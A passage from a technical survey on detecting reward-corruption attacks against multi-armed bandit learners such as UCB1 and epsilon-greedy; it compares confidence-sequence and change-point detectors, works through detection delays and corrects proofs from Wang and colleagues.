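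Their setting is simpler in that they assume one change, after which the data come from a new fixed distribution, whereas an attacker can change each reward differently. The false alarm bound still applies because it concerns only data in which nothing has changed, but the results on detection delay do not carry over directly.

Shekhar and Ramdas present the forward detector as a warm-up, then replace it because it becomes slow after a long clean period. Their second detector also builds a confidence sequence backwards from the latest observation, and raises an alarm when the forward and backward sequences contradict each other. With the radii of the worked record, the second detector would raise an alarm on pull 5, because the latest reward alone gives an interval whose upper end is 0.392, far below 0.624.

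The faster detector has a weaker guarantee against false alarms because it starts a new backward sequence at every step, and each sequence adds another chance of error. Shekhar and Ramdas prove only that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, where α is the error probability of each sequence. For α = 0.001 this is about 500 observations, and α must be about 0.0000005 to guarantee an average of a million. The forward rule can directly guarantee at most a 5 percent chance of any false alarm over the whole horizon.

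### What the radius assumes

The false alarm bound requires the learner to know a σ that is large enough for the noise. Suppose the learner uses σ = 0.1 in the two-arm example, but the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first interval then misses the true mean about 12 percent of the time, instead of 0.2 percent. With the true σ twice the assumed one, the tail bound for n pulls shrinks only like 1/√n. Its sum over all n is infinite, so the argument no longer limits false alarms.

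For clicks, σ = 1/2 is always large enough, but it is larger than necessary when clicks are rare. At a click rate of 0.05, the standard deviation is only 0.22. For data between 0 and 1, Shekhar and Ramdas use a confidence sequence that adapts to the observed variance, which narrows the intervals for articles with rare clicks. An attacker may be able to widen them again by increasing the variance of the rewards.

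The bound also requires the arm's mean to stay fixed, so δ does not limit the probability of alarms caused by drifting click rates. For example, with ten articles and δ = 0.05, the test raises an alarm if an article's observed click rate falls from 0.15 over its first 70,000 displays to 0.10 over the next 70,000.

### Narrower radii and heavier tails

The factor n² inside the logarithm makes β wider than it has to be. Shekhar and Ramdas quote a confidence sequence by Howard and colleagues whose radius, for noise with parameter σ and error probability α, is

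1.7σ √( (log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / n ).

The number of pulls now enters through a double logarithm, which hardly grows. To cover N arms, the learner sets α = δ/N. The table compares the two radii for two arms, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It also shows the radius that would suffice if the learner looked only once, at a number of pulls fixed in advance.

| Pulls | One look at a fixed n | β(n,δ) | Log-log radius |
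|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.0094 | 0.0193 | 0.0136 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00081 | 0.00045 |

The log-log radius is narrower than β from the fourth pull on, and 44 percent narrower by a million pulls. Replacing β with it preserves the false alarm bound and lets the test detect smaller changes. The gain is greatest for the target arm, which is pulled far more than any other arm during an attack, but is slight or negative for an arm that the attacker has suppressed after two or three pulls. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can shrink faster than √(log log n / n).

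Some rewards, such as purchase amounts, are occasionally so large that the sub-Gaussian condition fails. If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ², Chebyshev's inequality can replace the tail bound. It limits the probability of an error of at least x to σ²/(nx²). But with the same shares δ_n, the radius becomes σ√(π²Nn/(6δ)), so the intervals would widen as n grows.

Wang and Ramdas solve this by replacing the plain average with an estimator that limits the influence of extreme values. Their best confidence sequence requires only a known bound on the variance. It reaches the log-log rate with high probability, and in their experiments it is almost as narrow as the sub-Gaussian ones. They also explain that some bound of this kind is necessary, because no useful interval for the mean exists without one.

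The method can miss attacks because an estimator that downweights extreme values also downweights a single huge manipulated reward. The attacks on UCB that need the least manipulation use such a reward. If the learner still chooses arms by their plain averages, the attack can succeed while the test's estimate barely changes.

### Intervals that allow for corruption

A learner that assumes a limit C on the total change to an arm's rewards can use the wider radius β(n,δ) + C/n. These intervals remain valid under any attack within the limit. If they still contradict each other, the attacker has changed the arm's rewards by more than C in total, except with probability δ. In the worked record this proves very little at first, because the alarm on pull 8 still occurs only for C up to about 0.03, while the true total is 2.80.

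*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) constructs a confidence sequence of this kind for bandits in which an arm's mean reward depends on its features. The attacker sees the arm and the clean reward before choosing the change, as in a reward attack. The radius again consists of a noise term and a term proportional to the known limit C. The algorithm keeps the second term small without trying to identify false rewards. It gives less weight to rewards from arms whose features it has seen little of, where one false reward could do the most damage.

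For an arm with two pulls, C/n is half the limit, which usually makes the interval useless. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, avoid such small samples by giving every arm a minimum probability of being pulled in each round. They measure corruption by adding up the largest change to any arm in each round, and allow an expected total of up to N·T^b for some b below 1/2. Under this condition they prove that, for large T, each arm's average is approximately normally distributed around the true mean, so the textbook confidence interval is valid.

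The guarantee strengthens slowly as the number of rounds grows. With two arms, a million rounds and b = 1/4, the permitted total corruption is about 63, and each arm receives at least 22,000 pulls on average. If all the corruption falls on one arm with that many pulls, it shifts the arm's average reward by about 0.003, which is nearly as large as the standard error when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Reducing the ratio of this shift to the standard error tenfold would take 10⁸ times as many rounds. The result also covers only a fixed horizon and a modified version of the randomised algorithm EXP3, so it provides no interval for UCB1 and none that a learner can check after every round.

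A different assumption limits the share of false rewards instead of their total size. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, construct intervals that are valid at all times if corruption affects at most a known fraction ε of the data. For distributions with only a variance bound, they prove that the width of such intervals cannot in general fall below σ√ε, however much data arrives. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01. In a bandit, this requires the strong assumption that ε holds for each arm separately. If an attacker changes all 12,400 rewards of the best article, the corrupted share is only 1.2 percent across a million rewards but 100 percent for that article.

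Shekhar and Ramdas suggest using these intervals in their detector to find genuine changes despite some false data. When a learner is under attack, the alarm should instead report the false data.

Choosing ε is also a problem. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) notes that earlier intervals for the mean under this kind of contamination require a known ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that an unknown ε is much harder to handle because the error of a robust estimate depends on ε. The learner therefore cannot calculate how wide the interval must be, and has to allow for contamination even when the data contain none. The homogeneity test can use narrower intervals because they only have to be valid when nobody has changed a reward.

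## How much data and how large a change detection needs

The homogeneity test is useful only if it also detects attacks, since a test that never raises an alarm has no false alarms either. For a single arm, a short calculation gives the number of rewards and the size of change that guarantee an alarm.

### A sufficient condition for one arm

Let B_n be the average change over an arm's first n pulls, so that the observed mean is the clean mean minus B_n. Suppose that every clean mean stays within β of the true mean, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The clean means after m and n pulls then differ by less than β(m) + β(n), so the observed means differ by more than

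|B_n − B_m| − β(m) − β(n).

The test raises an alarm when the observed means differ by at least β(m) + β(n). An alarm by pull n is therefore certain once

|B_n − B_m| ≥ 2β(m) + 2β(n)

for some m smaller than n. The radii count double because the test requires a distance of β(m) + β(n), and noise can hide up to the same amount again. The condition holds for any pattern of changes, including changes that vary in size or depend on the clean rewards.

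In the simplest case, the attacker leaves the first m rewards alone and subtracts c from every later one. Then B_m = 0 and B_n = c(1 − m/n), and the condition becomes

c(1 − m/n) ≥ 2β(m) + 2β(n).

Shekhar and Ramdas prove the same inequality for their forward detector, using the full width of each interval (2β here). The version with B_n extends the inequality to an attacker who keeps adjusting.

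As n grows, the left side of the inequality approaches c and β(n) shrinks to zero, so c must exceed 2β(m), which requires a minimum number of clean pulls. Even when c is large enough, the learner needs enough altered pulls to lower the average.

With ten arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.056 after 100 clean pulls, so the shift must exceed 0.112 to guarantee an alarm. For a shift of c = 0.5, the condition first holds at pull 168, where the left side is 0.202 and the right side is 0.201, so the alarm comes after at most 68 altered rewards. This limit rises to 461 for c = 0.2 and about 38,000 for c = 0.12. For c = 0.11, an alarm is not guaranteed however long the attack lasts.

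| Clean pulls m | Shift must exceed | Altered pulls needed, c = 0.5 | Altered pulls needed, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 3 | 0.48 | About 5,600 | No guarantee |
| 10 | 0.30 | 61 | No guarantee |
| 30 | 0.19 | 50 | About 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 68 | 461 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 184 | 577 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 591 | 1,582 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 1,973 | 5,046 |

More clean data shortens the detection delay at first, then lengthens it. With c = 0.5, the delay is shortest after 20 to 30 clean pulls. Beyond that, the old rewards keep the running average high, and the delay grows roughly like √m, as Shekhar and Ramdas also find for their detector.

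These figures assume the worst noise the radius allows, so most alarms come earlier. If the clean means equaled the true mean, a difference of β(m) + β(n) would be enough, and the alarm in the first example would come at pull 128 instead of 168. In the worked record with four clean and four altered rewards, the condition guarantees an alarm only by pull 25, but the alarm came on pull 8.

A single change must be much larger to be detected when it comes late. Right after m clean pulls, a change of size a moves the average by a/(m + 1). In the ten-arm example, guaranteeing an alarm takes a = 2.6 after one clean pull and a = 22.6, or 226σ, after 100. A reward changed that much would be obvious on inspection, so a learner that runs this test should also check individual rewards.

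### Why too few clean rewards defeat every test

The need for a minimum number of clean pulls is partly a weakness of this test and partly unavoidable. Shekhar and Ramdas point out that if the change comes after a single observation, the whole record could plausibly have come from one unchanged distribution, so no method can realistically detect the change.

With normal noise, the limit is easy to calculate. Compare an attack that begins after m clean rewards with a world without an attacker, in which the arm's true mean is lower by c. From pull m + 1 on, the rewards have the same distribution in both worlds. Only the first m rewards can tell the two apart, even for a learner that knows both means. The best possible test with a 5 percent false alarm rate therefore detects the attack with probability

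Φ(c√m/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and c = 0.05, this is about 13 percent after one clean reward, and it reaches 95 percent only after 44. Waiting longer doesn't help, because later rewards add nothing to the comparison.

The homogeneity test needs 620 clean rewards to guarantee an alarm for the same shift, about fourteen times as many. Part of the difference arises because the means are unknown and the test checks ten arms after every pull. The rest arises because the sufficient condition is stricter than necessary. A better test could therefore need considerably fewer clean rewards, but it would still need some.

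### Shorter delays after a long clean period

The √m growth, however, is avoidable, because it arises from comparing an old average with a newer one that still contains all the old rewards. The backward confidence sequences of Shekhar and Ramdas let the detector compare the old rewards with the recent ones alone. If the forward intervals contained the true mean up to the change, the expected delay is at most 3u/(1 − α). Here α is the error probability of each sequence, and u is the smallest number of altered rewards for which the interval widths after m and after u rewards add up to less than c. A longer clean period narrows the first interval, so this bound never rises with m. In one of their simulated trials, the mean of normal data with variance 1 moved from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and the detector raised the alarm 464 observations later.

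*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) strengthens the earlier detector's guarantee against false alarms by replacing its backward confidence sequences with ordinary ones. The new detector starts a confidence sequence at every observation and raises an alarm when all the sequences started so far have no common point. The average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/α, roughly double the earlier bound, and the bound on the delay stays the same.

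Their follow-up also describes a way to keep the stronger guarantee. If the sequence that starts at observation s gets an error probability proportional to 1/s², the probability of any false alarm stays below a fixed level, and for most confidence sequences the delay then grows only with the logarithm of m. For sub-Gaussian rewards and N arms, this leads to the radius

√( (2σ²/k) · log(π⁴Ns²k² / (18δ)) )

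for the sequence that starts at pull s, after k rewards. The same reasoning as before shows how much faster the alarm becomes in the ten-arm example. After 10,000 clean pulls, a shift of 0.5 is certain to trigger it within 11 altered rewards instead of 591, and after 100,000 clean pulls within 12 instead of 1,973.

This version still needs clean rewards, and it does worse than the homogeneity test when there are very few. After three clean pulls, it needs about 100,000 altered rewards to guarantee detection, compared with 5,600 for the homogeneity test, because its first interval is slightly wider. It also has to store the arm's whole history and update a sequence for every past pull, whereas the homogeneity test stores two numbers per arm. The extra computation gives a large improvement for an arm with a long clean record.

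### The shortest possible delay

How far could a cleverer test go? The classical answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data reveal that they come from one distribution and not another. For an altered distribution P₁ and a clean distribution P₀ with densities p₁ and p₀, it is

D(P₁‖P₀) = the average of log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) when x comes from P₁.

Each altered reward adds this much evidence on average. Lorden proved in 1971 that if a detector runs for at least 1/α clean observations on average before a false alarm, its worst-case expected delay is at least about

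log(1/α) / D(P₁‖P₀)

when α is small. The bound holds even for a detector that knows both distributions.

For normally distributed rewards, a shift of c gives D = c²/(2σ²), so halving the shift quadruples the shortest delay. With σ = 0.1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about one altered reward for c = 0.5, seven for c = 0.2 and 111 for c = 0.05. Clicks carry less information, so if an attacker lowers the best article's observed click rate from 0.15 to 0.05, D is only 0.051 and the bound is about 270 displays.

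For normally distributed rewards, the detector with backward sequences matches Lorden's bound up to constants and slowly growing factors if the clean period is long enough. The follow-up paper proves a similar result for any rewards between 0 and 1, such as clicks. Its theorem requires at least 64 log(64/(c²α))/c² clean observations, which is about 144,500 displays for the two click rates and the same α. This requirement comes from the proof and is probably far larger than necessary.

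### When altered rewards arrive slowly

These numbers count pulls of one arm, and an attack on a bandit learner makes it pull the attacked arm rarely. UCB1 returns to an arm that looks worse by 0.3 only when the arm's bonus, 3σ√(log t/n), reaches 0.3. For σ = 0.1, this happens when n = log t. The arm gets its tenth pull at about round 22,000 and its twentieth at about round 485 million. Each new reward takes nearly three times as many rounds as the one before.

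The same thing can happen to the guarantee of an alarm by pull 168. Suppose the arm is truly 0.1 better than the target, and UCB1 has already pulled it 100 times when the attacker starts subtracting 0.5 from its rewards. If the noise is neutral, the alarm comes at pull 128, when the arm's average has only just fallen below the target's and UCB1 still pulls the arm often. If the noise hides the change for longer, the alarm may not come until pull 168, which takes about 140 million rounds to reach. By then the arm's average is 0.1 below the target's. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on how far the average can fall before UCB1 almost stops pulling the arm, which leads to a condition on the gap.

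Researchers studying genuine changes in rewards encountered this problem before anyone studied detection of attacks. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, call it the problem of insufficient samples. In their setting, every arm's mean stays fixed for a while, then jumps at an unknown time. Each arm has its own detector, but only the detector for the pulled arm gets a new reward each round, so most detectors get too few samples. To fix this, their learner pulls a uniformly random arm with a fixed probability in each round and follows UCB otherwise. With ten arms and a 1 percent probability of a random pull, the 68 altered rewards in the example arrive within about 68,000 rounds on average, instead of possibly 140 million.

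### Three algorithms that force exploration

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, CUSUM-UCB, uses a classical detector known as the cumulative sum test. The detector averages an arm's first M rewards to get a baseline. For each later reward it adds

baseline − reward − η

to a score, which it sets back to zero whenever it would become negative. A second score tracks increases in the same way. When either score reaches a threshold h, the algorithm discards that arm's old rewards and starts afresh. The analysis assumes rewards of 0 or 1, changes of at least 3η with η known in advance, and more than NM rounds between changes, so that there is time to collect a baseline for every arm.

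Suppose the detector monitors the best article with an exact baseline of 0.15 and η = 0.03. Once the observed click rate falls to 0.05, the score rises by 0.07 per display on average, and the expected delay is at most (h + 1)/0.07. The expected number of false alarms in T displays is at most 2T exp(−rh), where r is about 0.43 for this article. To keep this bound below 0.05 for a million displays, h must be about 41, which makes the expected delay at most 600 displays. Liu and colleagues set h to around log T for a single change, which is about 14 here. This reduces the delay bound to about 210 displays but raises the false alarm bound to more than 5,000. They aim for low regret, and a false alarm only makes their learner relearn some estimates. That many false alarms would be too many for a learner that treats every alarm as evidence of an attack.

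Even the cautious setting is much faster than the homogeneity test. With σ = 1/2, ten articles and δ = 0.05, the homogeneity test needs about 4,700 clean displays before an alarm is guaranteed for a drop of 0.10. If the drop comes after 70,000 clean displays, the alarm may take another 69,000 displays. The cumulative sum test is faster mainly because it is set for a change of known size and soon discards uninformative old rewards. The comparison also favors the cumulative sum test by assuming an exact baseline, which is never available in practice. By the standard bound for averages, about 2,900 clean displays are enough to estimate the baseline to within 0.03 of the true rate with 99 percent probability.

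Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, use a simpler detector. Their algorithm, M-UCB, takes the last w rewards of an arm, adds up each half, and restarts the learning for all arms if the two sums differ by more than a threshold. It reserves a fraction γ of the rounds for pulling every arm in turn. The theory asks for more than w⌈N/γ⌉ rounds between changes, and each change must move at least one arm's mean by

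2√(log(2NT²)/w) + 2√(log(2T)/w)

or more.

For a change of 0.5, ten arms and a million rounds, this requires a window of about 1,400 rewards. If a tenth of the rounds go to forced exploration, changes must be at least 140,000 rounds apart. For the drop of 0.10 in the click rate, the window is about 35,000 rewards, and changes must be at least 3.5 million rounds apart, which is longer than the whole horizon. Cao and colleagues report that M-UCB still works well on real click data that violates the assumption. This is good evidence that the algorithm reduces regret, but it gives little information about how reliable any single alarm is.

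Both algorithms need some idea of the smallest change that matters. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, remove this requirement with GLR-klUCB. Its detector tries every point at which the arm's mean could have changed. In the notation of *Diminishing Exploration* (2024), a study of how much such learners need to explore, it raises an alarm after n rewards when, for some split s,

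s · kl(μ̂_{1:s}, μ̂_{1:n}) + (n − s) · kl(μ̂_{s+1:n}, μ̂_{1:n})

reaches a threshold. Here μ̂_{a:b} is the average of rewards a to b, and kl(p,q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two click rates p and q. The sum is large when the averages before and after the split both lie far from the overall average.

Besson and colleagues' learner does not need to know c, the size of the smallest change, but its regret bound is proportional to 1/c² and so grows as c shrinks. They prove near-optimal regret only for problems with few and large changes. Cao and colleagues had rejected this kind of detector as needing too much computation to run online, since it must try many splits after each reward.

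### What forced exploration costs

Collecting these extra rewards adds to a learner's regret. Besson and colleagues cite a result by Garivier and Moulines that if a learner has regret R on a problem without changes, its regret is at least a constant times T/R on some similar problem with at most two changes. When R is logarithmic, T/R is almost proportional to T. This happens because a learner with very low regret rarely pulls the arms that look poor, so it fails to detect when one of them becomes the best.

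To guard against this, Besson and colleagues suggest pulling every arm about once every √(NT/Υ) rounds, where Υ is the number of changes. With ten articles, a million rounds and one change, and ignoring constants, each article is displayed about once every 3,200 rounds, or about 316 times over the whole horizon. This rate suits a learner designed for low regret, but it gives only about half the 600 displays that the cautious cumulative sum test may need. Reliable alarms for a drop of 0.10 therefore require more exploration, which loses more clicks.

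Detection also needs more data when there are more arms. Liu and colleagues tested CUSUM-UCB by replaying clicks from the Yahoo! front page, where click rates drifted without any attack. Its regret grew roughly like t^0.69 with five articles and t^0.85 with 100, probably because each article received a far smaller share of the forced exploration.

Learners can drop forced exploration in two special cases. If all arms change at once, the learner can detect the change from the arm it pulls most. If means can only fall, a neglected arm cannot become the best without the learner noticing. An attack fits neither case, because the attacker can choose which arms to alter, and when the attack stops, a suppressed arm's rewards rise again while the learner is pulling other arms. The attacker can also alter the rewards from forced pulls. These pulls guarantee a steady supply of rewards from the suppressed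 arm, but the rewards help detection only if earlier and later ones differ.

By contrast, when an attacker makes an arm look too good, the learner pulls that arm all the time. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026) study a player who sets the rewards of a UCB learner through legal moves in a repeated game. The player first makes one action pay well, then lowers its reward while the learner keeps choosing it because of its earlier high rewards. They remark that a change-point test can expose this trap if the drop exceeds the smallest change the test can detect.

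In one example, the reward falls from 1 to 0.45 at round 1,002, while the alternative gives 0.55. The UCB learner stays with the first action until round 4,528. With a simple test for falling rewards, it leaves at round 1,005, and the other player's gain of about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds becomes a small loss. The rewards in this experiment contain no noise, so the drop is easy to detect. But with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the one-arm condition still guarantees an alarm within about 160 rounds of the drop, because every round adds another altered reward.

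## When a successful attack on UCB1 or ε-greedy is detected

The one-arm condition shows how far an attacker can move an arm's average before an alarm is certain. To succeed, the attacker must also make the learner prefer the target arm, which requires a large move if another arm is much better. Wang and colleagues combined these two requirements to prove that if an arm's first reward is high enough, an attacker who avoids the alarm cannot lower the arm's average far enough for UCB1 to abandon it.

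### A limit on undetected target pulls

Let r_1 be the first reward that the learner observes from arm 1, and let

D = r_1 − μ_K − β(1),

where β(n) is short for β(n,δ). D is the amount by which this reward exceeds the target's true mean, beyond what the confidence radius allows for noise. Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues covers a UCB1 learner that runs the homogeneity test. If D is positive and no alarm occurs in T rounds, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ the number of target pulls is at most

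max{ 3C(T)/D, 81σ² log T / D², (π²N/(3δ))^(2/5) }.

The second term grows logarithmically and the third is constant. To get more target pulls than these two terms allow without causing an alarm, the attacker must therefore incur an attack cost of at least D/3 per target pull, so a successful attack is impossible for large T.

With σ = 0.1, ten arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 0.36. If arm 1's first reward is 0.66 above the target's mean, D is 0.30. Over 10,000 rounds, the second term is 83 and the third is 13, so an attacker with C(T) of 8 or less gets at most 83 undetected target pulls. To get 9,900, the attacker needs 3C(T)/D to be at least 9,900, so C(T) must be at least 990.

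### Why UCB1 keeps returning to arm 1

The proof compares the indices of arm 1 and the target. If there has been no alarm, any two of arm 1's intervals overlap, including the one after its first pull. Its observed mean after n pulls is therefore above

r_1 − β(1) − β(n) = μ_K + D − β(n).

UCB1 adds the bonus 3σ√(log t/n) to this mean. The bonus is at least β(n) when

π²Nn²/(3δ) ≤ t^4.5,

and because n is smaller than t, this holds whenever t is at least (π²N/(3δ))^(2/5), which is round 14 in the example. From then on, arm 1's index is above μ_K + D.

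If the learner nevertheless pulls the target after M earlier pulls of it, the target's index must be at least as high as arm 1's. The target's index is at most the sum of its clean mean, C(T)/M for the attacker's changes, and the bonus 3σ√(log t/M). C(T)/M is at most D/3 if M is at least 3C(T)/D, and the bonus is at most D/3 if M is at least 81σ² log T/D². When M meets both conditions, the learner can pull the target only if the clean mean of the target's first M rewards is more than D/3 above its true mean.

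This is very unlikely for so many rewards, but the published proof of this step has a gap. Wang and colleagues apply the tail bound to the target's clean mean conditional on the target having been pulled exactly M times. The bound does not hold under that condition, because the number of pulls depends on the rewards.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) describes both the downward bias that UCB1 causes by neglecting unlucky arms and an upward bias that arises when sampling stops at a high average. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that the direction of the bias can also depend on which runs are considered. In one of its examples, a test stops when the sample mean crosses an upper boundary, or at a fixed maximum length. The final mean is too high on average over all runs, but too low on average in the runs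 that end without a crossing. M in the lemma is even harder to handle, since it depends on r_1 and on an attack cost that is unknown until the last round.

The lemma survives if the proof covers every possible M at once, as the confidence radius does. For a fixed M, the probability that the average of the target's first M clean rewards exceeds μ_K by at least 3σ√(log T/M) is at most

exp(−(M/(2σ²)) · 9σ² log T / M) = T^−4.5.

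The sum over M = 1, …, T is T^−3.5, so the limit holds for every M with probability at least 1 − T^−3.5. When M is at least 81σ² log T/D², the limit is at most D/3, which gives the required contradiction. The lemma is therefore correct, except that the maximum must be rounded up to a whole number, and its probability of failure is at most T^−3.5 instead of 1/T³.

Only increases to the target's rewards count in this argument. The attacks of Jun and colleagues never change those rewards, so in the example they get at most 83 target pulls without an alarm, however much the attacker subtracts from the other arms' rewards. The factor of 3 in the lemma also understates how much the attacker must add to the target's rewards to get undetected pulls. With the exact terms, 9,900 undetected pulls in the example require adding at least about 2,790 in total, because the attacker has to raise the target's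 average by nearly D.

### From the lemma to a detection probability

Corollary 1 of Wang and colleagues turns the lemma into a probability of detection. Take any attack on UCB1 that succeeds with probability at least 1 − q for large T, and any positive margin Δ_0. A run without an alarm falls into one of two groups:

- The first reward r_1 is at most μ_K + β(1) + Δ_0, so the lemma gives no useful limit.
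- The first reward is higher, so D exceeds Δ_0. For large T the lemma then allows fewer target pulls than success requires, so the attack fails in this run, unless the lemma's own rare exception occurs.

The attack fails with probability at most q. Adding everything up gives

P(no alarm) ≤ P(r_1 ≤ μ_K + β(1) + Δ_0) + q + T^−3.5.

The published version has q/(1 − 1/T³) in place of the last two terms. That form requires the lemma to hold conditional on no alarm, which the proof does not show. For UCB1 the two versions are almost identical, since T^−3.5 is 10^−14 at 10,000 rounds.

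A smaller margin Δ_0 makes the condition on r_1 easier to meet, but the guarantee then requires a larger T. With σ = 0.1 and Δ_0 = 0.1, the logarithmic term is 746 at T = 10,000, far below the number of target pulls in a successful attack. If Δ_0 is 0.01 instead, the term is 8,100 log T, which exceeds T until about round 93,000.

If the attacker leaves the first reward unaltered, the gap between the arms determines how likely r_1 is to be high enough. The sub-Gaussian tail bound limits the probability that r_1 falls √(2σ² log(1/p)) or more below μ_1 to at most p. An attack is therefore detected with probability of at least about 1 − p − q if

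Δ_1K > Δ_0 + β(1) + √(2σ² log(1/p)).

In the example, with Δ_0 = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the right side is 0.10 + 0.36 + 0.24, or about 0.70. For normal noise, the table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens for smaller gaps.

| Gap Δ_1K | Probability that r_1 exceeds μ_K + β(1) + Δ_0 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.4 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |

A gap of 0.7 is seven times the standard deviation of the noise, so a single reward from each arm would usually be enough to tell which is better. Wang and colleagues answer that true means in their model have no upper limit, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee covers the attacks that lose the learner the most reward per pull, but most bandit problems in practice are harder than this, since a learner that could rank the arms after one pull each would have little need for UCB1.

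### What random exploration changes

An ε-greedy learner has no uncertainty bonus to offset β(n), which is large while arm 1 has few pulls. If there is no alarm, arm 1's mean is still above μ_K + D − β(n), but the argument applies only once arm 1 has enough pulls to bring β(n) down to D/3. The random rounds provide these pulls, but they also add some pulls of the target that no test can prevent.

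Lemma 4 of Wang and colleagues includes both effects. It assumes ε_t = min{1, cN/t} with c of at least 3. Let a be the number of pulls at which β(a) = D/3, and let

G = c(1 + log(T/(cN)))

be the average number of random pulls of the target. If D is positive and there is no alarm, then

N_K(T) ≤ G + √(3G log(1/η)) + max{ A_1 log T, 81σ² log T / D², 3C(T)/D, A_2 }

with probability at least 1 − η − T^−3.5 − 1/log T, for any η between 0 and 1. The constants are A_1 = e^(5a/9 − 1) c²N² and A_2 = cN e^(a/(6c) − 1/2).

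As with UCB1, undetected target pulls under ε-greedy grow only logarithmically unless the attacker keeps corrupting rewards, but the constants are much larger. In the example with D = 0.30, a is about 26. With c = 3, A_1 is about 600 million, and the bound falls below T only after about 15 billion rounds. The corresponding limit for UCB1 was 83 pulls in 10,000 rounds.

Much of this comes from Wang and colleagues adding up, over all later rounds, the probability that arm 1 still has too few random pulls. The number of pulls never goes down, so checking it once is enough. They also overestimate arm 1's random pulls by a factor of about two. The single check makes up for this error and leaves the lemma true, with 1/(cN log T) in place of 1/log T. A direct calculation that treats the number of random pulls as Poisson gives a 95 percent probability that arm 1 has enough pulls by about round 1.8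 million. This is still slow, but about 8,000 times sooner than the lemma implies. A learner that explores more reaches this point much earlier. With c = 500, for instance, the first 5,000 rounds are all random and give each of the ten arms about 500 pulls.

Corollary 2 follows from Lemma 4 in the same way as Corollary 1 from Lemma 3. For large T, an attack that succeeds with probability at least 1 − q against ε-greedy is detected with probability at least

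1 − q/(1 − η − T^−3.5 − 1/log T) − P(r_1 ≤ μ_K + β(1) + Δ_0).

The division again treats the lemma as conditional on there being no alarm, which makes a difference here. At 10,000 rounds, 1/log T is 11 percent. With η = 0.05 and q = 0.05, the published formula subtracts only 6 percentage points for everything except the first reward. Adding the failure probabilities, as the argument requires, subtracts 21. With the single check and c = 3, the amount subtracted falls to about 10. The gap condition is the same as for UCB1 because it concerns only the first reward.

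### The first reward has to be genuine

Wang and colleagues write that the first reward is "out of anyone's control", but their model lets the attacker change any reward, including that one. Corollary 1 remains true if the attacker changes it, because r_1 is the reward the learner observes. But if the attacker always lowers r_1 below the threshold, the probability in the corollary is 1 and the corollary no longer guarantees anything. The gap condition requires an unaltered first reward, since it uses the true mean μ_1 to predict r_1.

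Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB meets this requirement because it doesn't change the rewards in the first N rounds. Their attack on ε-greedy doesn't meet it because, in their analysis, the learner pulls the target first and the attacker then lowers the first reward of every other arm to at least 2β(1) below the target's.

The homogeneity test can still detect that attack, but for a different reason: the attacker lets the arm's average reward rise after the first pull. In the example with ten arms, suppose an arm is 0.5 better than the target. The attacker sets its first reward 0.72 below the target's average. If the target has had 100 pulls by the time the learner returns to the arm, the attacker now needs to keep the arm's average only 0.11 below the target's. With neutral noise, the arm's average on the third pull is 0.61 above its first reward, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.60.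 An attacker could avoid this alarm by keeping the average at its first level, but would have to reduce the arm's later rewards by more.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

The gap condition can never hold for clicks. With σ = 1/2, ten arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 1.80, but a reward between 0 and 1 can't exceed the target's mean by more than 1. D is therefore negative whatever the first click record contains, and neither Lemma 3 nor Lemma 4 applies. After one pull, the interval extends 1.80 on either side of the reward, so it covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and can't rule out any later average.

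Choosing a larger δ does not solve the problem. With σ = 1/2, β(1) is below 1 only if δ exceeds 0.445N, which is 0.89 even with two arms. A smaller σ could help if the rewards vary little, as some scores on a fixed scale do. With ten arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 3.6σ, so the learner would have to know that σ is below 0.28 for β(1) to be below 1.

This limits Wang and colleagues' claim that their test can easily protect most existing bandit algorithms. Their proofs support the claim for rewards with large gaps and little noise, but not for the news site. The test still works on clicks, but it needs more than one reward before its intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

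### When the first m rewards are untouched

The same argument works if the attacker leaves arm 1's first m rewards alone and m is large enough. This is a derivation from the proof of Lemma 3, not a published result. Suppose all clean means stay within β of their true means, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. After m pulls, arm 1's observed mean is then above μ_1 − β(m). If there is no alarm, its mean after any later number of pulls n is above

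μ_1 − 2β(m) − β(n).

UCB1's bonus offsets β(n) as before, so arm 1's index stays above μ_1 − 2β(m). Before the m-th pull the index is even higher, because all the rewards are clean. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with

D_m = Δ_1K − 2β(m)

in place of D. A gap above 2β(m) is therefore enough to rule out a successful undetected attack for large T, except with probability δ + T^−3.5. The table gives the smallest m for ten arms and δ = 0.05.

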